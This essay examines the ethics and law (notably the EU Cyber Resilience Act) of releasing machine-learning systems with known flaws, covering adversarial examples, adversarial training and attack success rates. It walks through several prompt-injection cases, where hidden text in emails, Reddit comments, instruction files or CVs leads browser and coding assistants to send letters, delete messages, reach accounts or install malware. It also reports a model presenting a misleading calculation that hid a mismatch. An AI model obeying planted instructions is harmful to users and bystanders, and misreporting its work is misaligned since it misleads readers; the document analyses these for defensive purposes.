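# Releasing machine-learning systems with known vulnerabilities: professional responsibility and the duty to build in robustness first

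## Learned systems and why they are released with known flaws

A learned system is software whose behaviour comes mainly from parameters fitted to data rather than from rules that programmers wrote. Examples include image classifiers, speech recognisers and the language models behind chatbots. Companies routinely release such systems knowing some of the ways they fail, and some of these failures have no known complete fix. Whether companies may do this, and on what conditions, is a question for engineers' professional ethics and for the law of negligence and defective products. The answer depends largely on how the software works, because flaws in a learned system are not much like ordinary bugs, which a careful firm can find and remove.

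### How a system gets its behaviour from data

To write a program that names the animal in a photograph, a programmer would have to spell out by hand what separates a panda from a gibbon in any posture and any light, and such rules soon fail. Developers instead collect many correctly labelled photographs and set up a neural network, a long formula that turns the pixel values of an image into a guess. The formula contains adjustable numbers called parameters, often millions of them, which start out random, so the first guesses are worthless. Training repeatedly compares a guess with the label, computes an error that is larger the worse the guess, and shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that reduces the error. If all goes well, the formula ends up labelling most new photographs correctly too. Language models are trained in much the same way, with text in place of photographs and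 the next word in place of the label. Developers usually add a further round of training that rewards the kinds of answer they want.

No one writes down what a learned system should do with each possible input. *Responsible Engineering*, a 2023 textbook chapter, describes such components as "learned from data and without specifications and guarantees". The developer knows how the system did on the test examples and has to infer how it will behave on other inputs.

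### Four ways of failing

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, so that a learned system produces a wrong output. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes the standard example, in which the image classifier GoogLeNet correctly labelled a photograph of a panda but labelled it a gibbon with high confidence after researchers added a faint pattern. The pattern comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). Whereas training adjusts a model's parameters to reduce the loss on fixed images, their method keeps the parameters fixed and shifts every pixel by the same tiny amount, in whichever direction increases the loss. The change to an image x is ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y)), where J is the loss, θ the parameters, y the correct label and ε the size of the shift.

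Pixel changes too small to see can alter a system's answer because their effects add up. In the simplest models, the output is a weighted sum of the pixel values. If n values each move by ε in the direction that favors a wrong answer, and the weights have an average size of m, the sum moves by ε × m × n. This can be a large change, since n can run to hundreds of thousands in a photograph. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks behave enough like weighted sums to be vulnerable in the same way. One of their networks misread 89.4% of the handwritten digits they had altered, with an average confidence of 97.6% in the wrong answers. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) defines an adversarial example as one designed to cause a mistake, so the alteration need not be invisible. Theorists are still studying the problem, for example in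 *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026).

Learned systems also fail without an attacker, when they meet inputs unlike their training data. Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues (2019), in *Failure Modes in Machine Learning*, report an experiment with two agents, programs that learn by trial and reward, in a simulated world containing lava. During training, both agents learned to reach their goal and avoid the lava. When the testers moved the lava slightly, the agents no longer avoided it.

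Language models also make confident false statements, often called hallucinations. Anthropic's July 2026 system card (a published account of a model's test results) for its model Claude Opus 5 gives an example. On a multiple-choice accounting question, the model calculated 3,300, which was not among the options. It answered about 3,600 and presented this as the result of a subtraction, leaving out the figure that would have exposed the mismatch. Nothing in such an answer shows a reader that it is wrong. Anthropic found misleading accounts this serious in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored, but people who tried the model before release also complained of overconfident claims and made-up data.

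Most of what follows concerns prompt injection, in which a language model reads instructions hidden in other material and follows them as if its user had given them. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a test on Atlas, a browser with an assistant that can click and type on the user's behalf. An attacker sends the user an email containing an order to write a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. Later, the user asks the assistant for an out-of-office reply. The assistant goes through the mailbox, finds the planted order, and sends the resignation instead.

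That attack came from OpenAI's own testing, but outsiders have carried out similar attacks on products on sale. *Agentic Browser Security*, by the rival browser company Brave, describes one against Perplexity's browser Comet. Brave hid instructions behind a spoiler tag in a Reddit comment, and when a user asked Comet to summarize the page, its assistant went into the user's accounts. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) found such instructions widespread on real websites, though site owners put some of them there to keep automated visitors away.

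### Why these are not ordinary bugs

Findings from October 2026 show both kinds of fault. Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (2026) reports on attacks by the firm Forever Security against several programming tools with built-in browsers. In Microsoft's VS Code, a web page opened from the user's disk may read only the files in its own project folder, but a background script launched by the page escaped that check and could read any file on the machine. This is an ordinary bug, because a programmer can locate it, say what the check left out, and test whether a repair works. Microsoft had declined the report, saying that VS Code asks users whether they trust a folder, and there was no fix by the end of the month. In Cursor, the researchers instead attacked the language model, using a command hidden behind a harmless-looking button.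 Help Net Security notes that this attack depends on the model and "doesn't work every time".

When a classifier calls a panda a gibbon, by contrast, every line of its code may be doing exactly what the programmer intended. The error comes from the combined effect of a vast number of parameters, none of which is wrong on its own. Developers can retrain the system or build ordinary code around it, but they have no faulty line to correct. Sometimes it is unclear whether anything has malfunctioned. Forever Security also found a planted instruction file on a customer's computer that directed coding assistants to install malware. According to TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware*, this was not a bug and the companies had nothing to patch, because the assistants are designed to follow files of that name. That seems too generous to the design, which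 may be flawed even if it works as intended.

Tests of learned systems produce rates, whereas tests of ordinary code often produce a yes or a no. For attacks, the usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempted attacks in a stated test that achieve their aim. This rate depends a good deal on the test. In *BrowseSafe++* (2026), planted instructions in their original wording succeeded on at most 4% of tasks. When the attacker could revise them and try up to 64 times, they succeeded on 31% to 95%, depending on the model.

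Training a system against one failure can also change what it does elsewhere, because all of its behaviour draws on the same parameters. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained a digit classifier on altered images in 2014, its error rate on such images fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. In a related run, the error rate on ordinary digits also fell, from 0.94% to 0.84%. That side effect was welcome, but others may not be. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 is more accurate than its predecessor but makes slightly more false claims of fact. The two models differ in many respects, so this cannot be attributed to any particular repair, but it does mean that a maker cannot assume a version that is better overall is better on every known failure. The 2014 repair was also incomplete, since the classifier still misclassified more than one altered digit in six, and its average confidence in those remaining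 mistakes was 81.4%.

### With and without an attacker

Siva Kumar and colleagues, of Microsoft and Harvard, wrote their catalogue to give engineers, lawyers and policymakers a common vocabulary. It lists eleven intentional failures, in which an adversary sets out to subvert the system, and six unintentional ones, in which the system produces "a formally correct but completely unsafe outcome". The catalogue is now dated and has no separate entry for prompt injection or confident false statements, though prompt injection fits easily among the intentional failures and false statements among the unintentional ones.

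Seven of the eleven attacks do not break the usual technical rules of access, according to the same paper. For example, someone who fools a face-recognition camera with specially patterned glasses is showing it a face, as its users are meant to do, without stealing a password or entering a closed system. The maker can hardly call this a break-in, because the weakness lies in how the product handles input that it is designed to accept.

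A vulnerability is a failure that someone can trigger on purpose to cause harm, though the same weakness can also cause an accident. The lava experiment involved no attacker, but anyone who knew its result could move the lava to trigger the failure on purpose. The catalogue also warns that a stop sign knocked down by the wind is a more realistic problem for a self-driving car than an attacker who doctors the image of one. Makers who prepare only for attackers may miss the more common danger.

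### Who is exposed, and what a maker can do

Four parties matter when a learned system is released. The developer builds the system, and the deployer puts it to use in a product or service. OpenAI is both for Atlas, whereas a start-up that builds a shopping assistant on Claude is a deployer with Anthropic as its developer. Here, "maker" means whichever of them decides on release. The user chooses the product and can at least read the warnings, but the bystander has made no choice. *Responsible Engineering* describes a wheelchair user who was trapped in a street crossing because a delivery robot was blocking the dropped kerb. With prompt injection, the bystander is less visible but could be anyone whose confidential letters are in the user's mailbox.

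A maker who knows of a flaw before release can fix it, mitigate it (lower the chance or the harm of failure without removing the cause), restrict what the system may do or who may use it, warn people, delay release, or abandon the product. In practice makers combine these options. Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, from August 2025, announced an extension that lets Claude act in a user's browser and reported the results of 123 attack tests. Without safeguards, 23.6% of the attacks succeeded. In one, an email posing as a request from the employer's security team got Claude to delete the user's messages without asking. New safeguards stopped that attack and cut the overall success rate to 11.2%. Anthropic then blocked high-risk sites such as financial services, limited the trial to 1,000 subscribers, advised them to avoid sensitive sites, and put off general release until the percentages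 were "much closer to zero".

The company argued for release on the grounds that such assistants are useful, that others were already appearing, and that internal testing cannot reproduce the variety of the real web. The appearance of rival products is evidence of commercial pressure, but not of user safety. The argument from testing is stronger, because some evidence comes only from use, but it supports a small, closely monitored trial much better than a general launch. OpenAI also says that prompt injection, which it compares to online scams, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and that its nature makes firm guarantees of security hard to give. If so, delaying release until there is a fix would amount to abandoning the product. OpenAI was working on defences against these attacks well before it released Atlas in October 2025, and Fortune (2025) reported that security researchers demonstrated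 successful attacks soon after.

Some critics would accept that conclusion, or come close. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) called 11.2% "a catastrophic failure rate" and doubted that anyone should release such assistants without complete protection. He granted that Anthropic had measured the rate in a mode it did not recommend, in which Claude acts without human intervention. *Building Browser Agents* (2025) holds that even minimal failure rates are unacceptable where an assistant can reach email or a bank account. Anthropic still opened the extension to all subscribers on its Max plan in November 2025, with a measured rate of 1.4% on a different and more persistent test. It conceded that even 1% "still represents meaningful risk".

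Warnings are the easiest option to provide but probably the weakest, and a warning on a user's screen doesn't reach bystanders. OpenAI advises users to keep the assistant logged out of their accounts when possible, give it narrow tasks, and read each confirmation request carefully. Gal Weizman of Forever Security told Help Net Security that people click "Trust" on such prompts because the tool is useless otherwise.

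### A browser assistant that fails one time in a hundred

The discussion below returns to one invented example with invented numbers. A company has built a browser assistant that reads web pages and acts in its user's accounts to answer mail, book travel and pay bills. Before release, the company's testers tried it on hostile pages, which contain hidden instructions, and it followed those instructions on 1 page in 100. The company has tried the defences it knows of, and none brings the rate to zero.

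Most pages are not hostile, but a one-in-a-hundred risk of hijacking from each hostile page accumulates. If encounters are independent, a user whose assistant meets k hostile pages has a 1 − 0.99ᵏ chance of at least one hijacking, which is about 10% for ten pages and 63% for a hundred. Across all users, a million encounters would lead to about 10,000 hijackings. Attackers who keep revising their pages would succeed more often.

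The rate is an invented round figure, close to the attack success rate at which a real company widened access. It is not meant to represent the state of the art. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that no attack succeeded in any of 129 browser scenarios against Claude Opus 5 with its strongest safeguards on, although 3.7% of attempts succeeded with the safeguards off and extended reasoning on.

So the company knows roughly how often its assistant will fail and how an attacker would make it fail, though it cannot name anyone who will be harmed. Leaving aside for now what the law counts as knowledge, what does knowing about a flaw oblige its maker to do?

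## When a vulnerability counts as known

The company with the browser assistant knows that language models are open to prompt injection, and that attacks on its own assistant succeed on 1 hostile page in 100. It cannot predict which sentence on which page will work next year. Whether the company "knew of the vulnerability", and what it has to do about it, depends on whether "vulnerability" means the general weakness, the measured failure rate or the specific attack.

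### Four states of knowledge

Sometimes a maker knows only that a class of flaw affects every system of a certain kind. That is a reason to test the product for the flaw and to design it on the assumption that the flaw is there, but it isn't enough to forbid release. Image classifiers in general misread some altered pictures, and a rule against selling anything that contains one would ban photo albums that sort pictures of pets. The decision to release should depend on the harm the flaw could do in the particular product. A photo album that mislabels a cat harms nobody, but an attacker who hijacks an assistant can make it give away the contents of a mailbox.

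The duty becomes much stronger once someone has demonstrated the flaw in the product itself. The maker then has evidence of how the attack works and what an attacker gains, so it can no longer call the danger theoretical. It makes little difference who demonstrated the flaw. Microsoft declined the report about file access in VS Code, but after reading it the company had what it needed to check the claim. A firm also can't excuse itself by saying that its testers saw the hijackings but the executive who approved the launch did not, because every firm would then keep such findings from its executives.

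A maker may also not know about a flaw that a competent firm in its position would have found. This ignorance should not release the maker from its duty, because the people exposed are in just as much danger. It is hard to say how much testing is enough, since two honest tests of one assistant can give very different answers, as *BrowseSafe++* showed. No maker can be responsible for every flaw that an unlimited search would find. But it seems fair to expect makers to test with attacks that others have already published, and to try more than once, because real attackers do both.

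Lastly, there are flaws that nobody could have known about. A company that sold a mail-reading assistant before anyone had described prompt injection did no wrong by failing to test for it. (Product liability law has a related but disputed defence for undiscoverable risks.) Once researchers published the first attacks, the excuse no longer applied to any such company, and companies needed to re-examine assistants already in use.

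### The firm that would rather not test

Suppose a rival sells a similar assistant. Its engineers suspect that hostile pages would fool it, but its lawyers advise against testing because a court could later find a bad result in the company's files. The true failure rate is 5 in 100, but nobody measures it. If duties arose only from actual knowledge, the company that tested and found a rate of 1 in 100 might have to hold its product back, while the rival could go on selling one that fails five times as often. The careful company would also learn not to test next time.

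American law addresses part of this problem. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the US Supreme Court held that a company can count as knowing a fact if it believed the fact was highly probable and took deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. Carelessness alone does not meet that test. The belief is easy to show when a weakness is well publicised. Anyone who builds a browser assistant in 2026 thinks it highly probable that some hidden instruction will work on it, so a plaintiff would only have to prove that the developer deliberately avoided finding out.

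The rival's duty to its users should depend on what a reasonable test would have shown, because users run the same risk whether the firm skipped the test to avoid seeing a bad result or because it was in a hurry. The firm's motive should affect only how severely one judges it. One objection is that the rival only suspected a vulnerability, and the test might have come out well. This is a fair point about blame, and a reason to reserve the harshest penalties for firms that saw bad results and released anyway, but it matters much less to what the rival owes its users.

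### The Cyber Resilience Act

The most direct legal treatment of these questions is the European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024), a regulation on the security of hardware and software that connects to other devices or networks. Annex I, in the European Union's *Annexes to the Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, requires products to reach the market "without known exploitable vulnerabilities". Under the same sentence, manufacturers must meet this requirement "on the basis of the cybersecurity risk assessment" and "where applicable", so the ban is less absolute than that phrase suggests. According to *Cyber Resilience Act*, by the software firm noze, the maximum fine for breaching the essential requirements is €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

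Since 11 September 2026, the Act has required manufacturers to report vulnerabilities that attackers are already exploiting, as the European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026) announced. Most of its other provisions, including the rule on known exploitable vulnerabilities, apply from 11 December 2027, so no court has yet been able to enforce that rule.

According to *The new CRA guidance in practice* (2026), by the German security firm Schutzwerk, the rule applies to products that reach the market before that date only if someone substantially modifies them afterwards. A modification is substantial if it affects conformity with the security requirements or changes the purpose for which the manufacturer assessed the product. Ordinary security updates generally don't qualify. A browser assistant launched in 2026 could therefore receive routine security updates for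 years without coming under the rule, but the rule would probably apply once its maker let it pay bills.

Two official but non-binding documents help to interpret the Act. The European Commission's *FAQs on the Cyber Resilience Act* (2025) come from its staff and do not represent its official position. The fuller guidance of 27 July 2026 gives the Commission's own reading. However, *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026), from the independent guide cyberresilienceact.eu, points out that only the Court of Justice can interpret EU law authoritatively.

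### What makes a flaw exploitable, and what makes it known

Article 3 defines an exploitable vulnerability as one that an adversary could use effectively "under practical operational conditions". In its *CRA Known Exploitable Vulnerabilities at Launch FAQ* (2026), the compliance vendor Sorena AI explains that a flaw may fall outside this definition if it works only in a laboratory or under conditions that the product would never meet in use. It adds that a flaw can meet the definition even if nobody has attacked a real user yet, whether or not a patch exists.

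The Commission's staff also accept that compensating controls count. These are safeguards elsewhere in the product that stop an attacker from exploiting a weakness. SAFECode, an industry body for software security, suggests that manufacturers ask whether there are controls "that prevent exploitation". For learned systems, whether a control counts depends heavily on how "prevent" is read. Suppose the company adds a confirmation screen before any payment, and users wrongly approve one fraudulent request in five. If every hijacking led to such a request, a million encounters with hostile pages would produce about 2,000 fraudulent payments instead of 10,000. The screen would greatly reduce exploitation but not prevent it. If the company instead removed the payment function, no planted sentence could make the assistant pay anyone, although the model would be just as easy to hijack.

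The Act does not define "known". The Commission's draft guidance of March 2026, as Sorena AI summarises it, covered flaws listed in public vulnerability databases or prominently reported by reliable media. It also covered flaws that a manufacturer learns of privately, from a researcher's report or its own tests. Manufacturers would have had to check, within a limited time, that a report was true and applied to their product. A draft does not settle the question, but it is hard to see how a firm could claim not to know of a flaw that its own tests had found.

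Manufacturers must also assess the product's security risks, and test it effectively and regularly for as long as they support it. Without these duties, the word "known" would reward the rival that refuses to test. The law firm Orrick explains in *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) that repeating the same tests unchanged is not enough, because manufacturers have to review whether new threats call for new tests. After release, manufacturers must also correct, withdraw or recall a product once they know "or have reason to believe" that it does not meet the requirements. The rival might escape the charge of selling a product with a known vulnerability, but it would probably breach the duties to assess and test. This reaches the same result less directly, and only if an authority examines how the firm works as well as what it had on file.

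### Flaws found just before launch, and the question of cost

Testers often find vulnerabilities in the last weeks before a release. *Product Risks Today* (2026), by the law firm Freshfields, describes how the July guidance deals with this. The manufacturer may weigh a short delay against releasing on schedule, but it must decide on the basis of risk, considering how severe the flaw is, how easily an attacker could exploit it and what harm would follow. A genuine reason to delay a repair might be that a slightly later version would also fix other flaws, or that an immediate repair would needlessly take a critical system offline.

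Sorena AI concludes more strictly from the Act and the staff's answers that a plan to patch later does not make it acceptable to sell a product with a flaw the manufacturer already knows to be exploitable. The two accounts are compatible only if the opening words about risk assessment give the manufacturer some discretion. Freshfields' examples suggest that this discretion is narrow, since in both of them a fix exists or is expected. There may never be a fix for prompt injection, and both OpenAI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre doubt that there will be.

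Orrick and Freshfields both report that, under the guidance, cost, commercial strategy and the manufacturer's own appetite for risk do not justify leaving a known flaw unaddressed. A company can presumably still choose the cheaper of two measures that both make the product safe enough. But the cost of adequate safety or a competitor's imminent launch does not justify selling a product that isn't safe enough. One of Anthropic's reasons for testing its browser extension in public was the arrival of rival products, which would not count as a justification on its own under this rule.

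If no available measure is good enough, the manufacturer may have to change the product's design, functions or intended purpose, according to Orrick. A warning is not a substitute. In Schutzwerk's example, a note telling customers to use a control system "in trusted networks only" does not replace a proper login on its control interface. By the same reasoning, advising users to keep a browser assistant logged out of their accounts could not be an adequate fix for an assistant sold on its ability to work inside them.

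### Unfinished software

The Act makes an exception for unfinished software. Under Article 4(3), a maker may release a non-compliant version only for testing and only for the limited period testing requires, and must visibly label it as non-compliant. Sorena AI adds that the maker should still assess the risks, follow the security requirements as far as possible and deal with any vulnerabilities found.

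This fits a short trial in which a few hundred informed volunteers try the assistant and report problems. It fits much less well when paying subscribers use a "preview" with no end date for their everyday correspondence, because they are trying to get their work done, whatever the release is called. Anthropic widened its extension trial within about three months, before the rule was in force, but a maker that did the same in 2028 would have to say when the test ended and the product began.

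The exception also does not protect bystanders, such as the people whose letters are in a volunteer's mailbox, who cannot read the label as the volunteer can. A maker that takes the purpose of the exception seriously would give its testers accounts with invented contents wherever it could, and accept learning somewhat less about real use.

### Which assistants the Act covers

Software that runs only on the maker's servers is generally outside the Act. Mondaq's *The EU Cyber Resilience Act's Vulnerability And Incident Reporting Requirements* gives the example of software that people access only through a browser. Users install the browser itself, however, and noze lists browsers among the covered products. An assistant built into a browser or downloaded as an extension therefore seems to fall within the Act.

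However, the language model behind it usually runs on a server. According to Schutzwerk, remote processing counts as part of the product when the product could not perform one of its functions without it and the manufacturer developed the software or had it developed under its own responsibility. A company that trains its own model for its own browser probably meets both conditions. A start-up that rents a model from another developer may not meet the second. Schutzwerk treats a third party's generic storage service as a dependency that the manufacturer must assess with due care, and a rented model looks similar. The start-up therefore could not ignore the model's weaknesses even if the model lay outside the product.

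The Act would ordinarily not apply if the same company offered the same assistant only as a website. An EU directive on network security covers many cloud services, but the launch rule in Annex I does not apply to them. The distinction makes little sense from the user's side, since the mailbox is equally exposed in both cases. Makers' duties to their users therefore can't depend entirely on this Act.

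### Databases made for bugs that someone can fix

Manufacturers usually learn of flaws in other people's software from public catalogues. The best known is the CVE List, which gives each disclosed flaw in a particular product its own number, so that customers can check whether their version is affected and whether there is a patch. Machine-learning systems fit this scheme poorly. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Lohn and colleagues, 2023), a report on a 2022 workshop of security and AI specialists, points out that weaknesses in these systems are hard to predict before training is complete, and that repairing them may require costly retraining.

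The catalogues have since begun to include such flaws. In 2025 Microsoft published CVE-2025-32711 for its Copilot assistant, which an attacker could induce to disclose a company's data by sending an email with hidden instructions. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers. A related catalogue, the CWE list, records types of weakness rather than individual flaws. Its entry CWE-1427 covers the general weakness behind the attack, the failure to neutralise outside text before a language model reads it. A CVE entry still cannot easily describe a flaw that can be exploited only one time in a hundred, or one that disappears and then returns when the maker retrains the model.

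The new reporting duty raises the same difficulty. A manufacturer that becomes aware of an actively exploited vulnerability has 24 hours to send an early warning, 72 hours for a fuller notification and, once it has a remedy, 14 days for a final report. "Actively exploited" means there is reliable evidence of a real attack. *Vulnerability Coordination* (Ruohonen and Timmers, 2024) compares the term with the "known exploited" vulnerabilities that American authorities track. Schutzwerk reports from a seminar by Germany's federal security office, the BSI, that a published demonstration is not enough. The deadlines would therefore not have applied to Brave's demonstration, which hid instructions for Comet on Reddit, but they would apply if a thief used the same trick on a paying user.

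But it is unclear what the manufacturer would report. If the vulnerability is the particular trick, each new wording that succeeds could require another report. If it is the model's tendency to follow planted text, one report covers every such trick, but the final report never comes because there is never a remedy.

### Is a permanent weakness a known exploitable vulnerability?

The uncertainty about what counts as one vulnerability also affects the launch rule. On a strict reading, the company's assistant has a known exploitable vulnerability and may not go on sale as it stands. Mondaq's *Does The EU Cyber Resilience Act Apply To Your Product* paraphrases the Act's definition of a vulnerability as a "weakness, susceptibility or flaw" that a cyber threat can exploit, and obeying strangers' instructions is surely a susceptibility. The testers exploited it under realistic conditions and told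 the company. The definition doesn't require that an attack succeed every time or that a repair be possible.

On a more lenient reading, a vulnerability is a specific flaw, such as a route by which a particular kind of hidden text gets past the safeguards. The company must close each route it finds and judge the general weakness of language models as a residual risk in its risk assessment. This reading gives weight to the opening words of the requirement. It also agrees with the guidance, since Orrick reports that the Commission does not expect manufacturers to eliminate all risk, only to address what remains well enough to meet the essential requirements. Its supporters can add that the strict reading would ban nearly every assistant that reads material from strangers, and that legislators who intended such a broad ban would presumably have said so.

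The lenient reading also has a weakness. A company could block the exact sentences its testers used, declare those routes closed and release an assistant that still follows a paraphrase of each one. The reading is credible only if similar attacks count as one route, and that route counts as closed only when fresh variants fail too. By that standard, the company with its 1 in 100 has not closed the route, because attacks still get through after it has tried every defence it knows.

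No official text, including the Act's definitions, settles whether a weakness shared by a whole class of systems counts as a known vulnerability. A recital on high-risk AI systems lists adversarial attacks among the AI-specific vulnerabilities that a risk assessment should consider. This slightly favours the strict reading, but the recital concerns what manufacturers must assess, not what they may sell. The July guidance works through 67 examples, and Orrick, Freshfields and Schutzwerk mention none about prompt injection in their accounts of it. According to Orrick, the Commission has indicated that later guidance may cover the overlap between this Act and the EU's AI Act. Technical standards might also help, but the Commission had not formally recognised any under the Act when the guidance appeared.

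The choice of reading probably makes little difference for the company's assistant. Even on the lenient reading, the company must judge the remaining risk by what is appropriate for a product that handles mail and money, without appealing to cost or to its rivals' plans. Ten thousand hijackings in a million encounters would be very hard to defend, so the company would probably have to remove the powers that make a hijacking harmful, as it would on the strict reading. The two readings give different results for an assistant that can only summarise pages. A planted instruction might still distort one summary in a hundred. The strict reading could keep this useful and fairly harmless product off the market, unless one says that an attacker who achieves so little has not used the flaw "effectively". The lenient reading is more sensible here, because the maker can release the summariser and has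 to consider how much harm a bad summary can do.

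## How much robustness can be built in before release

Developers cannot have a duty to make a system more robust than anyone knows how to make it, but they can still have a duty not to release it. Researchers have an exact definition of robustness for image classifiers and a standard way to train for it, but the resulting classifiers are still only partly robust. Language models have no comparable definition, so developers rely on measured attack success rates and on safeguards in the software around the model.

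### Robust accuracy

A classifier's ordinary accuracy is the share of test images that it labels correctly. Its robust accuracy is the share that it labels correctly under every alteration an attacker may make. Researchers have to specify which alterations count, and a common rule lets the attacker move each pixel value by at most ε. For N test images xᵢ with correct labels yᵢ, and a classifier f, the definition is:

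robust accuracy = (1/N) × (number of images i for which f(x′) = yᵢ for every x′ within ε of xᵢ in each pixel)

The unaltered image is one of the permitted versions, so robust accuracy can never exceed ordinary accuracy.

Suppose a classifier labels 9 of 10 photographs correctly, but for 3 of those 9 some permitted alteration would change its answer. Its ordinary accuracy is 90% and its robust accuracy is 60%. A tester may well report more than 60%, because nobody can try every alteration. If the tester's attack finds a successful alteration for only 2 of the 3 photographs, the measured robust accuracy is 70%. An attack therefore gives an upper limit on robust accuracy, which a better attack may lower. The digit classifier that Goodfellow and colleagues retrained in 2014 got 82.1% of altered digits right, but all the alterations came from a single quick method. A more thorough search might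 have lowered the figure considerably.

### Training against the worst alteration

The standard defence, adversarial training, makes the attack part of the training. The developer looks for parameters θ that achieve

min over θ of the average, over all training images, of [ max over x′ of J(θ, x′, y) ]

where J is the loss, as before, and x′ any permitted version of the image. The inner maximum is the loss on the worst version of an image. The outer minimum means choosing parameters that keep even that loss low.

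The developer takes a small batch of images and holds the parameters fixed while a program alters each image to raise the loss. The program usually takes several small steps of the kind Goodfellow and colleagues used, and after each step it reduces any pixel change larger than ε to ε. The developer then holds the altered images fixed, keeps their original labels, and adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on them. The next batch needs a new search because alterations that fooled the model with its old parameters may not fool it with the new ones. The search may miss the worst alterations, so the finished model can still have weaknesses.

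Each search step takes about as much computing as an ordinary training step, so training with ten search steps per batch takes about eleven times as much computing as ordinary training. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, put the multiple much higher, at 100 to over 1,000. Robust models also tend to need larger networks and more data, which may explain part of the gap.

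Robust models are usually less accurate on ordinary inputs too, according to the same paper. An ordinary model uses any pattern that helps it guess the label, including faint textures that have little to do with whether an animal is a panda. An attacker can easily fake such patterns. Adversarial training teaches the model not to rely on them, so it loses whatever accuracy they added on unaltered photographs. The 2014 digit classifier did not lose accuracy this way, but digits are an easy task. A hospital that bought a robust classifier for scans might get more wrong readings every day in exchange for protection against attacks that never happen.

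### What a certificate proves

For some images, a developer can produce a certificate, which is a proof that no permitted alteration will change the answer. The simplest case is a classifier that adds up weighted pixel values and answers "panda" if the total is above zero. If each pixel may move by at most 0.01, and the sizes of the weights add up to 300, no alteration can move the total by more than 0.01 × 300 = 3. An image with a total of 5 will therefore still be classified as "panda" after any permitted alteration, including those nobody has thought of.

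Developers have to calculate such limits for each layer of a neural network in turn. The limits get looser with each layer, so the proof fails for some images that are safe. Suppose the classifier in the ten-photograph example is certified on 4 photographs that it also labels correctly. Its robust accuracy is then at least 40%, and the attack test showed that it is at most 70%. A maker that publishes only the 70% gives buyers the best case and leaves out the guaranteed minimum.

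A certificate holds only for the images the developer checked and the alterations its definition covers. A certificate with a small ε offers no protection against the patterned glasses that fool a face-recognition camera, because the glasses change a few pixels by far more than ε. If a certificate is computed for a new, unlabelled photograph, it proves only that the covered alterations won't change the system's answer, not that the answer is correct.

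Text has no obvious equivalent of ε, the limit on how much an attacker may change an input. Adding one word to "pay the bill" can reverse its meaning ("don't pay the bill"), while a planted instruction can run to a page and leave the user's request unchanged. Without an agreed set of permitted changes, a developer cannot calculate a browser assistant's robust accuracy or certify the assistant in this way.

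### Why prompt injection has no equivalent of the SQL repair

Website builders faced a similar-looking problem and largely solved it. SQL is a language programs use to query databases. If a website pastes a visitor's search text straight into an SQL query, a visitor who types commands may be able to read or change the entire database. Programmers prevent this with a parameterised query, which they write in advance with a gap for the visitor's text. The database engine treats whatever the visitor types as a value to look up, never as a command.

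Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned in December 2025 against expecting prompt injection in language models to be fixed as SQL injection was. David C, the centre's technical director for platforms research, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that the SQL fix enforces a distinction the database already makes between instructions and data. A language model makes no such distinction, because it receives one run of text and predicts what comes next. If a recruiter's program tells a model to score a CV, and the CV contains a hidden order to approve the candidate, the model receives both as the same kind of text. Developers can train a model to give priority to their own instructions, or mark outside text as data, but he regards these as attempts to impose a distinction on a technology that lacks it.

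He compares the model to what security specialists call a confused deputy, a program that an attacker can trick into using authority the attacker lacks. Programmers can fix the classic cases, but he considers a language model "inherently confusable". He therefore argues that the people who build with it should reduce the chance and impact of an attack and treat the remaining risk as permanent. If that risk is unacceptable for a system's security, a language model may be unsuitable for it.

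The argument is strong against promises of complete protection, but weaker as a forecast of how often attacks will succeed, because training can make failures rare even without a built-in boundary. David C claims only "a good chance" that nobody will ever properly mitigate prompt injection as they did SQL injection. Delay in using a fix can also do as much damage as not having one. He recalls that SQL injection, first described in the 1990s, peaked around 2010, after SQL had become a core part of many websites and few of them had dealt with the risk.

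Developers train language models on attacks, which resembles adversarial training except that the search for attacks covers all possible wordings and is therefore easy to do badly. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers retrained a small model separately on successful attacks from two automated tools, 7,132 from one and 4,282 from the other. The model trained on the larger collection did worse against new attacks, which succeeded in up to 19 of 40 tasks, compared with 11 for the other. The researchers think the larger collection consisted mostly of a few tricks in thousands of wordings. Forty tasks is a small test, and the researchers chose tasks already known to be weak, but the model trained on the larger collection did worse in three of their four set-ups. Training on thousands of attacks is therefore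 little evidence of robustness unless the developer also reports how varied they were.

### Attack success rates that developers report

Many published defences did well against fixed lists of attacks and then failed once attackers could adapt to them.

The 11.2% attack success rate for Anthropic's browser extension in August 2025 came from tests covering 29 attack scenarios. Anthropic's *Piloting Claude in Chrome* also reports that new safeguards cut the success rate of four browser-specific types of attack from 35.7% to 0%. Anthropic had worked specifically on defences against browser attacks, so the 0% is good evidence about those four types but much weaker evidence about other types.

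By 2026 the pilot's test had become too easy. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reports that no attack in it succeeded against Claude Opus 5 and two related models, even without extra safeguards. The company replaced it with a test that used stronger attacks by professional testers. On the new test, attacks that reached Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 16.7% of the time with the strongest safeguards available in November 2025, the same month Anthropic had published a rate of 1.4% for its protected extension. The new rate was higher because the attacks were better and Anthropic had changed the model's settings and its method of judging success, not because the assistant had become worse. The 1.4% rate held only for the earlier test, so subscribers could not rely on it as the chance that a hostile page would succeed.

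The July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 covers three settings: writing code, operating a computer through its screen, and browsing. Anthropic used attackers that improve with experience. The figures below are for the model with extended reasoning.

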